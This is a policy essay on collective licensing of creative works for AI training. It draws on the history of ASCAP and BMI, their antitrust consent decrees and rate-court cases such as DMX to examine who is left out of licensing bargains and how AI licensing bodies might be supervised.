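American publishers have asked Congress for more freedom to negotiate jointly, and the proposed Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA) would give them an antitrust exemption to do so. Public Knowledge's *Is the JCPA Coming Back?* opposes the bill. An exemption would give local newspapers more bargaining power against Google, but newspapers negotiating together could also charge a small AI startup more than it could afford, and the startup would have no rival newspaper to turn to. Limiting the exemption to negotiations with the largest AI companies would reduce that risk.

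Competition law can also help publishers. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, describes how authorities in the European Union have used it to stop dominant platforms from undermining the press publishers' right, which covers online use of news articles. Platforms had often avoided paying for this use, and the authorities wanted to make the right a credible bargaining tool.

Almost the entire Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through one organisation, DPCMO, but even bargaining this broad may achieve little against a buyer that refuses to pay. DPCMO has interim agreements with Google, Bing and other search engines for the snippets in search results, although it is still arguing with Google about the final price. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI did not dispute having trained on Danish journalism but would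 not pay for it. She said OpenAI and other companies have often declined voluntary mediation or arbitration.

DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026. As of May, no Danish news organisation had a deal with the company. If the publishers win, they may all get paid, including small ones that OpenAI would never have approached. But so far, acting together has kept Denmark's largest publishers from taking the kind of deal OpenAI has offered large publishers elsewhere in Europe.

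## Who is left out of private bargains

The Danish publishers' group bargains for small newspapers as well as large ones, but many people affected by licences for creative work have nobody to bargain for them. A collecting society may refuse to admit them, or a buyer may never ask for their permission. Others belong to a group that gets a deal but receive little of the money. Readers and small AI companies may own none of the rights but still be affected by the terms.

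### How ASCAP shut out blues and country writers

By the 1930s, American songwriters needed ASCAP to earn money from radio. A station with a blanket licence could play another ASCAP song at no extra cost, but to play a song from outside the catalogue it had to find the owner and agree a separate price. Stations seldom needed outside songs, because ASCAP controlled 85% to 90% of American popular and classical music still in copyright, according to estimates cited in Timberg's *The Antitrust Aspects of Merchandising Modern Music*. Rosen's *Performing for profit* quotes the view that anyone outside ASCAP was "a nonentity in the music business".

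ASCAP's admission criteria left out whole genres. Rosen lists gospel, Latin music and what the industry then called "race" and "hillbilly" music, roughly the blues and country of the time. Garofalo, in *Media, Technology, and the African American Music Business*, counts six African Americans among ASCAP's 170 charter members and writes that the society excluded most Black artists. It did so even though Black artists had an audience. In 1920, Mamie Smith's recording of "Crazy Blues" was selling 7,500 copies a week.

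According to the website CAPS, ASCAP refused to admit the boogie-woogie pianist Meade Lux Lewis until after the magazine *Downbeat* publicised his case in 1942. ASCAP never gave a reason, so Lewis could not tell whether it objected to his race or to his music.

Sources disagree about how many members ASCAP admitted. Garofalo counts 170 charter members, while Jazz Age Lawyer's *100 Years of Whacking the Music Melon* (2021) counts 91 writers. Garofalo's figure may be higher because it includes publishers. For 1939, BMI's *History* gives about 1,100 songwriters and 140 publishers, while the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Buck* (1941) gives about 1,425 writers and 131 publishers. BMI's count of writers is probably too low, since BMI was ASCAP's rival and *Time* magazine printed almost the same numbers as the syllabus.

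The growth in ASCAP's membership after a 1950 court order is better evidence of exclusion. The order required ASCAP to accept any writer with at least one regularly published work. Timberg, who helped to frame the order as a Justice Department official, reports that the number of writer members rose from 2,040 in January 1950 to 2,943 about four years later. He accepts that economic conditions also affect membership, and competition from BMI may have made ASCAP more eager to recruit.

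Writers whom ASCAP turned away could start their own society, as composers for the Yiddish theatre did in 1932. But a national radio network could do without most of what a small society had to offer.

### The broadcasters' boycott of 1941

The excluded writers eventually got a way to be paid through BMI, a society owned by radio stations. ASCAP had charged stations 5% of their advertising revenue since 1932, and in 1940 it announced an increase. Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music* describes a plan to triple the fees, whereas the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Broadcast Music Incorporated* gives a rise of only 10%. The stations had already prepared BMI as an alternative. Under a plan by Sidney Kaye, a lawyer at the CBS network, each station pledged half of what it had paid ASCAP in 1937 and received shares in the new society. The shares paid no dividends, so the stations'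 return would have to come from cheaper music.

About 650 broadcasters had signed BMI licences by the end of 1940. On 1 January 1941 the networks and most stations stopped playing ASCAP music, which took more than a million songs off the air. The comedian Jack Benny could no longer play his theme tune, "Love in Bloom", on air. BMI had opened with eight songs of its own, but by the start of the boycott it was licensing some 36,000 copyrights. Stations filled the gaps with songs whose copyright had expired, above all Stephen Foster's "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair". They also played Latin American music, which ASCAP had largely neglected, and some of the blues and country songs that ASCAP had considered beneath it.

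The boycott ended in October. ASCAP agreed to take 2.75% of what NBC earned from selling network airtime and 2.25% for local programmes.

The excluded genres gained slowly. Rosen thinks BMI's early catalogue fell well short of its promises, because it relied on writers ASCAP had rejected and on swing versions of old tunes. But after the war BMI signed many African American rhythm and blues writers, and Rosen credits BMI-affiliated publishers with nearly all the famous early rock hits.

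Membership in a licensing society mattered to songwriters because a performing right pays the people who wrote a song, whoever sings it. Little Richard co-wrote and first recorded "Tutti Frutti", but Pat Boone had the bigger pop hit with it. When a licensed station played Boone's version, a society could collect money for the song's writers. A blues writer in the 1930s whose song became a hit for someone else had no society to collect for them.

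The remedy came from a rival that the broadcasters had set up to get cheaper music. Writers whom ASCAP had rejected could supply the broadcasters with songs that ASCAP did not control. If ASCAP had admitted these writers earlier, the boycott would have been much harder to sustain.

ASCAP's supporters told congressional hearings in 1956 and 1958 that BMI and the networks were conspiring to foist inferior music on the public, according to *The ASCAP-BMI Feud, Status Panic, and the Struggle for Cold War Consensus* (2021). Much of this was snobbery, but they were right to see a conflict of interest. A society owned by its customers has a reason to keep fees low, though the Museum of Broadcast Communications calls the charge that BMI favours broadcasters undocumented.

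Broadcasters needed other music because they could not legally play ASCAP's songs without a licence. An AI company that could not agree terms with the largest publishers might also turn to writers whom nobody else represents, but it would not have the same need if it expected to win on fair use.

### Musicians and artists whom nobody asks

American PROs now accept far more writers, yet many musicians belong to none. In 2025 the RITE Royalties Coalition told the U.S. Copyright Office that 45% to 60% of "local creatives" had no PRO. The estimate came from censuses of musicians that the company Sound Music Cities ran in several American cities. The National Independent Venue Association (NIVA), citing its own unpublished study, added that performers had written 94% of the songs they played in small venues.

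The share of songs outside the PROs could be lower than 94%, because many of the performers may have been members. If half of them were, and members and non-members played equally often, about 47% of the songs would be outside. NIVA also benefits if people think music licences cover little of what its venues' audiences hear, because its members pay for those licences.

Still, both submissions point to a real problem. Suppose a bar pays $1,500 a year for blanket licences and most of its acts play their own songs. An unaffiliated singer who performs there every month gets none of that money. She has presumably given the bar permission by agreeing to play, so the bar did not need a PRO's licence for her songs. Sound Music Cities similarly complained that venues' fees do not reach the artists on their stages. Joining a PRO would give her a way to claim, but someone with three bookings a year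 may reasonably decide it isn't worth the paperwork.

In AI licensing, the buyer usually decides whom to approach. Serena Dederding, general counsel of Britain's CLA, told a House of Lords inquiry in December 2025 that direct deals "tend to be between larger AI developers and larger publishing houses" and news organisations (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Other creators may lack the information, the means or the bargaining power to negotiate. The CLA was about to offer a collective licence for these creators, so it had an interest in describing the problem this way. But the deals that have become public since then match the pattern she described.

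DACS, a British society that represents 150,000 visual artists worldwide, told the committee that it had contacted almost every company that makes AI image generators and offered to license its members' work. Many replied that they would wait for the government's decision on copyright. DACS also has an archive of about 200,000 high-quality images, including some from the Andy Warhol Foundation that are available nowhere else. Reema Selhi, its head of policy, said no AI company had been interested in paying for them.

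In a DACS survey of 1,000 artists, 84% said they would license their work for AI if someone paid them. Selhi said the creators she represents earn an average of about £12,500 a year, so even a modest fee could matter to them.

An artist can also miss out when the rest of a book is licensed. The training licence that the CLA was preparing covered only text. DACS had not joined it because, without better information from developers, DACS could not tell which copy of an illustration a model had used. The same illustration may appear in a book, on its cover and in a photograph of a gallery wall. Under the CLA's licence, a children's author might therefore be paid for the words of a picture book while the illustrator got nothing.

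An opt-out scheme would include more of these people, but without asking for their consent. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the certifier Fairly Trained, told the committee that when he ran such a scheme at an AI company, fewer than 10% of the people who could opt out did so. He thinks many missed the email or did not understand it. Some were probably happy to take part, so the figure does not show how many objected.

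Newton-Rex, who is also a choral composer, said that choirs buy his sheet music, perform it and sometimes broadcast the recording. Nobody tells him when this happens, so he has no chance to opt the recording out of AI training even though it contains his composition, and better emails would not fix that.

### What reaches the author when a publisher signs

A writer can be covered by a large deal and still earn little from it. Newton-Rex told the committee that HarperCollins had licensed books to AI companies for $5,000 each. He did not say how much of that went to the author. An author with a half share would get $2,500, but one whose contract paid a 10% royalty on the fee would get $500.

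Timberg explains that in other parts of the music business, publishers usually held the legal rights, and writers had to rely on contracts to get their share. Some complained that unscrupulous publishers withheld it. ASCAP removed much of this uncertainty by dividing its revenue equally between writers and publishers and paying the writers directly. A songwriter who had signed a bad publishing contract still received the writers' half of the performance money.

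The CLA also pays authors, publishers and visual artists through separate societies. This protects authors from publishers that would keep the whole fee, but it does not settle what the authors' share should be.

Direct AI deals generally lack this protection, so authors and journalists depend on contracts they may have signed before AI licences existed. The default equal split in the Anthropic settlement does not oblige a publisher to pay authors half of a future training fee.

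Selhi described agreements such as the one between Getty Images and the AI search company Perplexity as "content deals rather than copyright licences". On this view, the buyer is paying for good image files and accurate descriptions of them, and the photographers may get nothing. Agencies add value by organising an archive, so a fair split would not necessarily give everything to the photographers.

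### How payout rules favour established names

Even when a society pays creators, its rules may reward those who were already successful. ASCAP first paid its members in April 1921, when it had $12,000 for 163 songwriters. It had collected records of performances from its customers, but processing them would have cost too much, so ten veteran songwriters sorted the members into four classes, based partly on how long their works had been in the catalogue and on their "prestige, reputation, qualifications, standing".

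| Class | Payment | Some of the writers in it |
|---|---|---|
| A | $166.82 | Irving Berlin, Jerome Kern, Victor Herbert |
| B | $78.76 | George Gershwin, Harry T. Burleigh |
| C | $14.49 | Fred Ahlert, Irving Caesar |
| D | $7.36 | Ira Gershwin, Vincent Youmans |

A writer in the top class therefore got almost 23 times as much as one in the bottom class. Jazz Age Lawyer notes that some of the top class were already in decline, and that Victor Herbert sat on the committee that placed him in that class. The committee recognised some younger talent, and older members had supported ASCAP for seven years without being paid. But a newcomer whose songs were suddenly popular had no reliable way to show that he deserved more.

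Time reported that ASCAP paid its members by fixed ratings, not by the number of performances. BMI claims that in 1939 thirteen firms, most of them allied with Hollywood studios, shared about 65% of the money ASCAP distributed. That cannot be 65% of the total, because half of the total went to writers. If BMI meant 65% of the publishers' half, the thirteen firms still received about a third of all the money.

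After the 1950 court order, ASCAP had to base payments mainly on performances, but it still rewarded past success to some extent. For writers, 20% of the money depended on current performances and 60% on a five-year average. The last 20% depended on the writer's rating under that average, multiplied by their years of membership.

Suppose two writers share $100 and their songs are played equally often this year. One has been a member for 20 years and has had the same number of plays in each of the last five. The other joined this year and had no plays before. In a simplified version of the formula, they would receive:

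| Part of the fund | Established writer | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Current performances ($20) | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Five-year average ($60) | $50.00 | $10.00 |
| Average multiplied by years of membership ($20) | $19.80 | $0.20 |
| Total | $79.80 | $20.20 |

The established writer gets nearly four times as much for the same number of plays. There was a case for this, because songwriters' incomes are erratic and smoothing them helps anyone who has a bad year. The old system also limited what some of its biggest stars earned. Timberg adds that about 50 leading writers accepted an annual cap in return for long-term security.

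Societies that license AI training could easily recreate the problem, because they lack usage data and past sales or streams are a convenient substitute. A debut novelist whose book helped train a model would then earn almost nothing compared with a bestselling author, whether or not the bestseller was more useful for training.

### Small AI companies, readers and users

At HarperCollins's price of $5,000 a book, licensing 100,000 books would cost $500 million. A startup with $20 million could license 4,000 if it spent everything it had. A publisher that licenses books to a large AI company generally has no duty to offer the startup a lower price, or to deal with it at all.

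A startup can more easily afford to share its revenue. When Newton-Rex worked at Stability AI, the AI company licensed 800,000 songs from an audio company for a share of revenue.

But sharing revenue does not help a company whose rivals pay nothing. Newton-Rex said he knew of investors who had turned down AI companies for licensing their training data, because those companies would have to compete with others that did not. He campaigns for licensing and did not name the companies, so it is hard to tell how common this is. The investors' reasoning makes sense, though, because patchy enforcement favours developers that refuse to pay.

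Readers and listeners have even less influence over the terms. American radio audiences had no say when the boycott removed most of their favourite songs. BMI assured nervous stations in a pamphlet that the public "does not miss what it does not hear". The boycott also introduced listeners to new kinds of music, which many of them liked, so people outside a bargain can also gain from it.

That could also be true of people who use AI assistants. If an assistant retrieves news only from publishers that its owner has signed, someone asking about a local election may get a fluent answer that leaves out the one newspaper that investigated a candidate, and is unlikely to notice. Licences could also improve the answer by letting the assistant read paywalled articles. The effect on users therefore depends on how wide the range of publishers is and whether users can find out who is missing.

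Performers can be in a similar position. Selhi mentioned that actors were worried about the use of their likeness. The copyright in a film usually belongs to its producer, who may be able to license the footage for AI training unless the actors' contracts or other laws prevent it. A developer could then train a model on hours of an actor's performances under a valid copyright licence that she never saw.

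### What a legal claim is worth to an outsider

Defenders of private bargains can reasonably answer much of this criticism by noting that no licensing scheme covers everyone and that a voluntary one takes nothing from those who stay out. For example, authors whose books were outside the Anthropic settlement class kept their claims. The Google Books settlement, by contrast, would have bound many foreign and academic authors who had never agreed to it.

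The blues and country writers whom ASCAP refused before 1941 also kept their copyrights, but the right to sue did them little good. When ASCAP defended its monopoly, it argued that a lone songwriter could not detect unlicensed performances in thousands of places and often could not afford to sue over those she found. That argument applied equally to the writers it had turned away.

AI makes infringement even harder to detect. Newton-Rex pointed out that OpenAI, in its paper on GPT-1, an early language model, named the collection of 7,087 books it had used for training. OpenAI described the books as unpublished, but they were self-published and under copyright. Because OpenAI had named the collection, the writers could find out that their books had been used. Developers have since become more secretive. An author may now have to get a model to reproduce her work to show that it was in the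 training data, which takes time and often fails.

The size of a claim also affects who can bargain, as it did for the novelist whose $3,000 claim was not worth a lawsuit. Suppose a composer has ten songs registered in the United States and could win $750 for each, or $7,500 in total. If she has a 50% chance of proving that a developer used them and a 40% chance of then defeating its fair use defence, her claim is worth $1,500 before legal costs. A publisher with 20,000 registered songs and the same odds has a claim worth $3 million. Only the publisher can credibly threaten to sue, even though each song has the same legal protection.

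An outsider's claim is worth most when she can prove the use and join others in a single case, as book authors did against Anthropic. It can also be valuable if whoever is using her work needs her permission for something they want to do next. In 1941, broadcasters' need for new songs helped the writers ASCAP had excluded more than decades of owning copyrights they could not enforce.

Newton-Rex has seen more demand for licences from AI music companies than from any other kind of AI company. He thinks this is partly because record labels are known for suing, often successfully. A songwriter without a label or publisher benefits little from that reputation.

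## Does court supervision make a licensing monopoly fair?

A songwriter who cannot afford to sue can still get paid by joining a large society, but the size that helps her also worries the society's customers. A radio station buys ASCAP's blanket licence because it covers millions of songs, so the station does not have to check each one. The more complete the catalogue is, the less the station can do when ASCAP raises the price. Since 1950 a federal court in New York has tried to limit the price while keeping the convenience of the blanket licence.

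### Why two catalogues do not compete like two shops

A broadcaster cannot respond to a higher ASCAP fee by buying more from BMI, because BMI licenses different songs. In 1979 almost every copyrighted American composition was in one catalogue or the other, and almost all broadcasters held licences from both. The two societies still had about 90% of the market in 2021, according to the Department of Justice's statement on closing its antitrust review of their consent decrees (Delrahim, 2021).

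In a made-up example, a pop station earns $100,000 a year more than a talk station, but only if it can play songs from both the ASCAP and BMI catalogues. Each society charges it $30,000. If ASCAP raises its fee to $40,000, the station pays, because it still earns more than it would as a talk station and BMI's songs cannot replace ASCAP's. If each society asks for $60,000, the station switches to talk and neither gets anything. When a customer needs both sellers, they can therefore charge more in total than a single seller would, and splitting ASCAP into ten societies could make the problem worse.

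The societies do compete for songwriters by promising better pay or service. That helps songwriters, but the money for better pay comes mostly from the same customers.

### What the consent decrees require

The U.S. government sued ASCAP on 26 February 1941, and ASCAP settled within a week. According to the Department of Justice, the complaint alleged that ASCAP's members had agreed to stop competing with one another and give ASCAP the exclusive right to license their works. ASCAP offered only a blanket licence, at prices the government called arbitrary. The government also sued BMI, which was new and much smaller, because radio stations had set it up together to gain bargaining power.

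The rate court came later, in 1950, when customers that could not agree a fee with ASCAP within 60 days gained the right to ask the court to set a reasonable one. BMI had no rate court until 1994, when it asked for one because it was tired of constant litigation over fees and of losing revenue whenever it withheld a licence during negotiations. In return, it offered to "give up to the Court its power to set its own prices", as McCuaig, Bester and other government lawyers later reminded the appeals court in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*.

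The main duties in the ASCAP decree each answer a particular abuse. BMI's decree differs in some details but has much the same effect.

| Duty | Abuse it answers |
|---|---|
| License the whole catalogue to anyone who applies in writing | Withholding music until the customer accepts the price |
| Take only non-exclusive rights from members | Stopping songwriters from undercutting the society with direct licences |
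| Offer real alternatives to the blanket licence | Charging the full fee to a customer that gets much of its music elsewhere |
| Offer similar customers the same terms | Favouring one customer over its competitors |
| Publish a list of works | Selling a catalogue that customers cannot check |
| Prove that a disputed fee is reasonable | Setting arbitrary prices |

The most important alternative for broadcasters is the per-programme licence. A television station with a $100,000 blanket licence owes the full amount even if it has bought the music for 40% of its programmes directly from songwriters. With a per-programme licence, it pays only for programmes that contain ASCAP music it has not already licensed. The price must also be low enough to make this a real choice. If ASCAP charged twice as much per programme as under the blanket licence, the station would save nothing by buying music directly.

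A customer can pay for fewer programmes but cannot insist on a licence for fewer songs. Around 1970 the television network NBC asked for a licence covering only the 2,217 ASCAP songs it used most on its variety shows, and the court held that ASCAP did not have to license only part of its catalogue.

The duties also need enforcement. In 2016 the government accused ASCAP of breaking its decree by making about 150 agreements that gave it exclusive rights, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Order*. Exclusive agreements stop songwriters from competing with ASCAP by offering stations a better price, which is the main form of competition the decree was supposed to preserve.

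The 2001 revision extended per-programme licences to internet services that resemble broadcasters. It also created a similar licence for background music companies and other online services, which pay by segment of their business, and reduced the court's oversight of how ASCAP treats its members. The U.S. Department of Justice supported the revision but warned that its effect on ASCAP's market power "may well be quite modest".

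### Why the Supreme Court allowed the blanket licence

CBS, then one of three national commercial television networks, argued that the blanket licence was price-fixing because thousands of songwriters who would otherwise compete were selling their work together at one price. American courts treat ordinary price-fixing as illegal *per se*, so sellers cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. For less clear-cut agreements, the courts use the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

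An appeals court agreed with CBS that the licence was illegal *per se*. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed, with one justice dissenting. It accepted that the songwriters had "literally" fixed a price, but pointed out that two business partners do the same when they decide what to charge.

The Court's main reason was that a blanket licence differs from anything a songwriter could sell alone. It gives a customer immediate access to millions of songs and protection against lawsuits, and it saves both sides the cost of negotiating and checking each use. Songwriters who want to sell this licence together have to agree on its price.

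CBS also had a choice, because ASCAP's members could license their songs directly and the trial judge found nothing that prevented CBS from dealing with them. CBS had bought blanket licences since the late 1940s and had never tried anything else. In the cinema industry in the 1940s, by contrast, ASCAP barred its members from selling film producers the right to perform the music in cinemas along with the right to record it. Cinema owners therefore had no practical way to avoid ASCAP, and they won in court.

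The Court held only that judges had to weigh the blanket licence's effects before deciding whether it was lawful. It sent the case back, and in 1980 the appeals court upheld the licence as offered to CBS under the rule of reason.

This reasoning fits a television network better than a bar. CBS could send a lawyer to negotiate for the music in a drama series. In an earlier case, both sides agreed that a radio station would find it nearly impossible to negotiate with every songwriter, but the court still upheld the licence, relying heavily on the consent decree. The right to a direct licence offers bars and radio stations little protection against a high price, so they have to depend on the rate court.

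### How the rate courts priced DMX's music

A dispute between the two societies and DMX, which supplied background music to restaurants, hotels and shops, shows how the court decides what is reasonable. In a typical year DMX used about 150,000 compositions from more than 14,000 publishers. It thought the societies charged too much, and in 2006 it started buying rights directly from publishers.

DMX offered every publisher the same terms. It put $25 a year for each customer location into a pool and divided the pool according to how often it played each publisher's music. At 70,000 locations the pool would be $1.75 million, so a publisher with 2% of the plays would get $35,000. By late 2010 DMX had signed 850 such licences.

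DMX still needed the societies for music it had not licensed directly, so it asked them for a blanket licence whose price would fall as its direct licences covered more music. A customer with no direct licences pays the maximum fee. The minimum, called the floor fee, covers the society's running costs and services such as protection against accidental infringement. DMX could not agree a price with either society, and two judges in the same New York court decided the cases separately in 2010.

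| Annual fee per location | ASCAP | BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Society's proposal | $41.21, then $49 from 2010 | $41.81 |
| DMX's proposal | $13.74 | $11.32 |
| Maximum set by the court | $13.74 | $18.91 |
| Floor set by the court | $3.00 | $8.66 |

BMI's maximum fee is $10.25 per location above its floor. If DMX had direct licences for 30% of the BMI music it played, it would save about $3.08 per location and pay BMI about $15.83.

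BMI based its proposal on a contract with Muzak, DMX's largest competitor. Muzak had agreed to pay $30 million over five years and had 165,000 locations, which is $36.36 per location a year. BMI added 15% because DMX's licence was more flexible.

In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. DMX Inc*, Judge Louis Stanton (2010) found that the rate Muzak had agreed to was not a reliable guide. Muzak had previously paid only $12 to $14 per location, and part of the increase apparently reflected BMI's agreement to drop a claim for about $5 million in back payments. Other background music companies had accepted the same rate, but they had no realistic chance to negotiate because BMI had reserved the right to seek back payments from any that went to court instead.

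The 15% premium raised a more basic disagreement. BMI's economist argued that the flexible licence should cost more, to discourage customers from using it. DMX's economist replied that in a competitive market, a seller who improves a product can recover only the extra cost of the improvement. Stanton agreed with DMX. As McCuaig and colleagues argued, the premium would have let BMI take back some of the money DMX saved through direct licences.

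Both judges relied on DMX's direct licences as evidence of a competitive price. In BMI's case, 40% of DMX's plays were of BMI music, so BMI's share of the $25 pool was $10. In ASCAP's case, the judge deducted 10% for other rights included in the direct licences, and ASCAP's share of the rest was $10.74.

This evidence was good but imperfect. DMX did not negotiate the $25, so publishers who thought it too low may have stayed away. Stanton found no credible evidence of this, and noted that some may have refused only because blanket licences were well established. Another of the largest publishers, Universal, turned DMX down after BMI guaranteed it $1.875 million in royalties from DMX's use of its music. Customers were in effect competing with BMI for Universal's permission, and BMI could use its income from blanket licences to win.

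Sony's music publishing business signed, but DMX paid it a $2.4 million advance and $300,000 for administration. The judges treated the advance as a cost of entering the market and did not add it to the $25. That was reasonable if, as DMX said, it expected to recover the money from Sony's future royalties. But Sony's terms were confidential, and smaller publishers who signed partly because Sony had done so may not have known about the advance.

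Both societies appealed. Denny Chin (2012) upheld both rates in *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. DMX Inc*, 15 months after he rejected the Google Books settlement. He held that a reasonable fee is what a customer would pay in a competitive market, so the court does not have to copy prices that a society obtained through its market power. If the fee ignored DMX's direct licences, DMX would pay twice for the same songs and have little reason to sign more.

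The result supports the decrees' design, since the non-exclusive rights that encouraged competition also gave the judges a price to work from. But rate-setting is uncertain. ASCAP and BMI did similar work for the same customer, yet BMI's floor fee was almost three times ASCAP's. The process was also slow. DMX asked for its licences in June 2005 and got a final answer in June 2012, six months before the period covered by the BMI licence ended. It could play the music in the meantime by paying interim fees, but a small company might not have been able to afford the lawyers and economists.

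### Do the decrees underpay songwriters?

Customers generally want to keep the decrees, which give them immediate access to both catalogues and prevent a society from threatening to cut off a station's music during a dispute. The MIC Coalition, which represents restaurants, brewers and others, warned that ending the decrees would bring a chaotic transition and possible price rises, the Lincoln Daily News reported.

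Songwriters and publishers say that having to license anyone who asks weakens their bargaining position. They also say that rules from the age of the phonograph do not suit streaming. Some publishers wanted to let ASCAP and BMI license bars and radio stations while negotiating with streaming services themselves, hoping for higher rates. In 2013 the rate courts held that the decrees did not allow this, so a publisher that wants to withhold its catalogue from Spotify has to withhold it from every customer of the society.

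The DMX rates give some support to the complaint about pay, since ASCAP received about a third of what it first asked for. But hundreds of publishers had accepted similar terms without a court order, so the low rate did not come from the judge alone.

The two sides also define market price differently. ASCAP told the U.S. Copyright Office that customers of the unregulated PROs now pay "true market value". That is the price a willing buyer accepts, but a station may accept it because it cannot operate without the songs. Chin's standard is the price that would result if sellers had to compete, which a judge can only estimate. His standard is better for a catalogue that customers cannot replace, although the result depends heavily on which evidence the judge chooses.

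The Justice Department reviewed the decrees between 2019 and 2021. It received more than 800 submissions and held a two-day workshop, then closed the review without proposing changes. Makan Delrahim, who ran its Antitrust Division, said that permanent decrees were not the answer and that songwriters should get market rates. He also acknowledged that customers relied heavily on the decrees, and recommended a review every five years. In *An Open Letter*, Matthews and O'Neill (2021), the heads of the two societies, said they were "disappointed" but encouraged by his reasoning.

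In the same statement, Delrahim strongly criticised compulsory licensing because it takes away an owner's right to refuse. For customers, ASCAP's duty to license anyone who asks works in a similar way. The decrees are easier to defend because songwriters can leave ASCAP but not a statutory licence. Leaving is still a poor option for songwriters who depend on ASCAP to collect from thousands of bars.

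A 2018 law made it harder to end the decrees quickly by requiring the Justice Department to notify Congress before it tries to terminate either one. The law also assigns fee disputes to different judges in turn, so the judge who oversees a decree no longer sets the rates.

### Performing rights organisations outside the decrees

The decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI. SESAC and Global Music Rights (GMR) can refuse to license a customer, and no rate court reviews their fees. Radio stations and film studios told the Copyright Office that writers usually have to give these two organizations exclusive rights. If so, a station that dislikes GMR's price cannot buy a license from the songwriter instead.

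A PRO does not need a large catalogue to have this power. BMI put GMR's at about 100,000 works, roughly 0.5% as many as ASCAP's 20 million. Many modern songs have several writers, and under fractional licensing each PRO licenses only its own writers' share. If a hit has three writers at ASCAP and one at GMR, a station with only an ASCAP licence cannot legally play it.

In 2016 the Justice Department tried to make ASCAP and BMI license complete songs, not just their members' shares, concluding that their consent decrees required it (*Justice Department Completes Review ASCAP and BMI Consent Decrees Proposing No Modifications*). An appeals court later disagreed in BMI's case. Songwriters had a reason to welcome the ruling, because co-writers with different performing rights organizations (PROs) can each keep their own arrangements. But it also means that each new PRO can add another bill for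 songs customers already play.

Customers complained about this when the Copyright Office asked for views in 2025. The American Hotel & Lodging Association said that existing PROs do not lower their prices when some of their music moves to a new one. The Office had warned in 2015 that regulating only some PROs could lead to "regulatory arbitrage", in which business moves to where the rules are weakest.

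Anyone can start a PRO in the United States without official approval, and some customers and competitors question what rights the newest ones can license. AllTrack's website featured the singer Billy Ray Cyrus, but BMI said it could find only one song he performed in which AllTrack held a share. AllTrack replied that anyone can search its catalogue and that it never claims rights it does not have. Another newcomer, Pro Music Rights, claims about two million works. BMI doubted that some of them, such as one titled "goodish mesothelioma", were real music.

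After the Office mentioned Pro Music Rights in a public notice, its parent company announced that the government had officially recognised it as a PRO. The Office told Congress that it had given no such recognition. BMI and GMR have criticised the newcomers, but they also compete with them for songwriters and fees, so customers need a way to check such claims themselves.

In December 2020, ASCAP and BMI launched Songview, a shared database that shows who owns what share of each song. GMR and SESAC agreed in 2025 to add their catalogues. A restaurant owner can use it to look up a song, but critics told the Office that it contained mistakes, carried a disclaimer about its reliability and did not let businesses download the data in a useful form.

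The coalition wants the law to require every PRO to keep its data current in one central database, and to deny statutory damages to any PRO that doesn't. This seems a sensible way to share the risk, because a bar should not face a large penalty for playing a song if a PRO never disclosed its share of that song. The ASCAP and BMI decrees already protect customers against some claims over works that the societies did not list properly.

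Larger customers have gained some supervision of SESAC by suing it. Local television stations and commercial radio stations brought separate antitrust cases, and in settlements in 2014 and 2015 SESAC agreed that arbitrators would set future fees if the two sides could not agree. Radio stations later sued GMR as well and settled in 2022. Arbitration with SESAC gives stations something like a rate court, but they got it because their industries could pay for years of litigation, and a bar that objects to SESAC's fee has no such agreement.

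### When an AI licensing body would need a rate court

Not every society selling AI licences needs a judge to set its prices. The Copyright Licensing Agency in Britain and STIM in Sweden are still trying to find customers, and a developer that thinks it can legally train without a licence can ignore them. Supervision would make sense only if courts or legislatures required permission for training and one body controlled material that developers could not replace.

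DMX's experience suggests that AI developers may need particular works less often than pop radio stations do. DMX, a background music service, could use directly licensed music for about 30% of its plays without customers noticing a change in quality, because a hotel lobby does not need particular songs. A developer training a general model can also replace one gardening book with another. But a company building a tool for doctors might have no substitute for the leading medical journals, and if one society licensed nearly all of them, it could set prices much as ASCAP once did.

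Joint selling would also have to save enough money to justify the loss of competition. That is plausible for a million small websites but much less so for five large news groups, which can each negotiate for themselves. If those five sold through one body at one price, it might be better to stop them than to have a court supervise them.

A judge would then need evidence of a competitive price. To provide it, authors would have to keep the right to license directly, and enough of them would have to use it for the deals to be representative. The judge could order developers to produce their confidential contracts, but many of these cover display or the settlement of old claims as well as training. BMI's contract with Muzak was a poor guide for a similar reason. Unclaimed works would have no direct licences, so a rate court could not have fully solved the problem of Google's monopoly over unclaimed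 books.

The rules would have to apply to every licensing body with this kind of power, or publishers could move their most valuable works to an unregulated one. The process would also have to be much faster than the seven years DMX's case took, since a developer might replace its model several times before learning the price. Interim fees would let training continue, with a refund or an extra payment once the judge decided.

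A duty to license every developer would be harder for many authors to accept than ASCAP's duty to license every radio station. A novelist may be happy for schools to use her book in AI tools but object to a company training a commercial chatbot on it. Under a rule like the one the rate courts applied in 2013, she would have to accept both or leave the society. An AI licensing body should let her choose which uses to allow, even though this would make its catalogue less complete.

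The American decrees are also based on the assumption that the seller is the stronger party. ASCAP licensed music to thousands of bars and stations, but a society for authors might have only a few possible customers, including Google and Meta. If those companies could refuse to buy until the price fell, a court that only limited what the society charged would protect the stronger side. Both sides would need the right to ask the court for a reasonable rate, as ASCAP and its customers have now, and a developer that kept using the works would have to pay it.

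## Can payment deals carry transparency and safety duties?

A court that sets a licence fee decides what a developer pays, but authors may also want to know what a model was trained on, and the public may want some assurance that the model is safe. A contract can include transparency and safety duties as well as a price. ASCAP's consent decree, for example, requires it both to charge reasonable fees and to publish a list of its works.

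A disclosure duty makes a developer say what it trained a model on. An output safeguard limits what the model produces or what users can do with the result. A system safety duty covers the whole model and might require the developer to test it for dangerous abilities, report accidents or let in outside auditors.

| Duty | Closest private deal | What the deal leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of training data | Anthropic's statement that its commercial models did not learn from two pirated collections | What the models did learn from |
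| Safeguards on output | Anthropic's agreement with music publishers to block song lyrics, and record companies' deals with Udio and Suno | Most harms other than copying and lost sales |
| Safety of the whole system | A 2022 settlement limiting who could use Clearview's facial recognition database | Testing, incident reports and outside audits |

The Clearview case was about privacy. No creative-work deal with public terms appears to include a system safety duty, though a confidential deal might.

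### Google's promises to authors and readers

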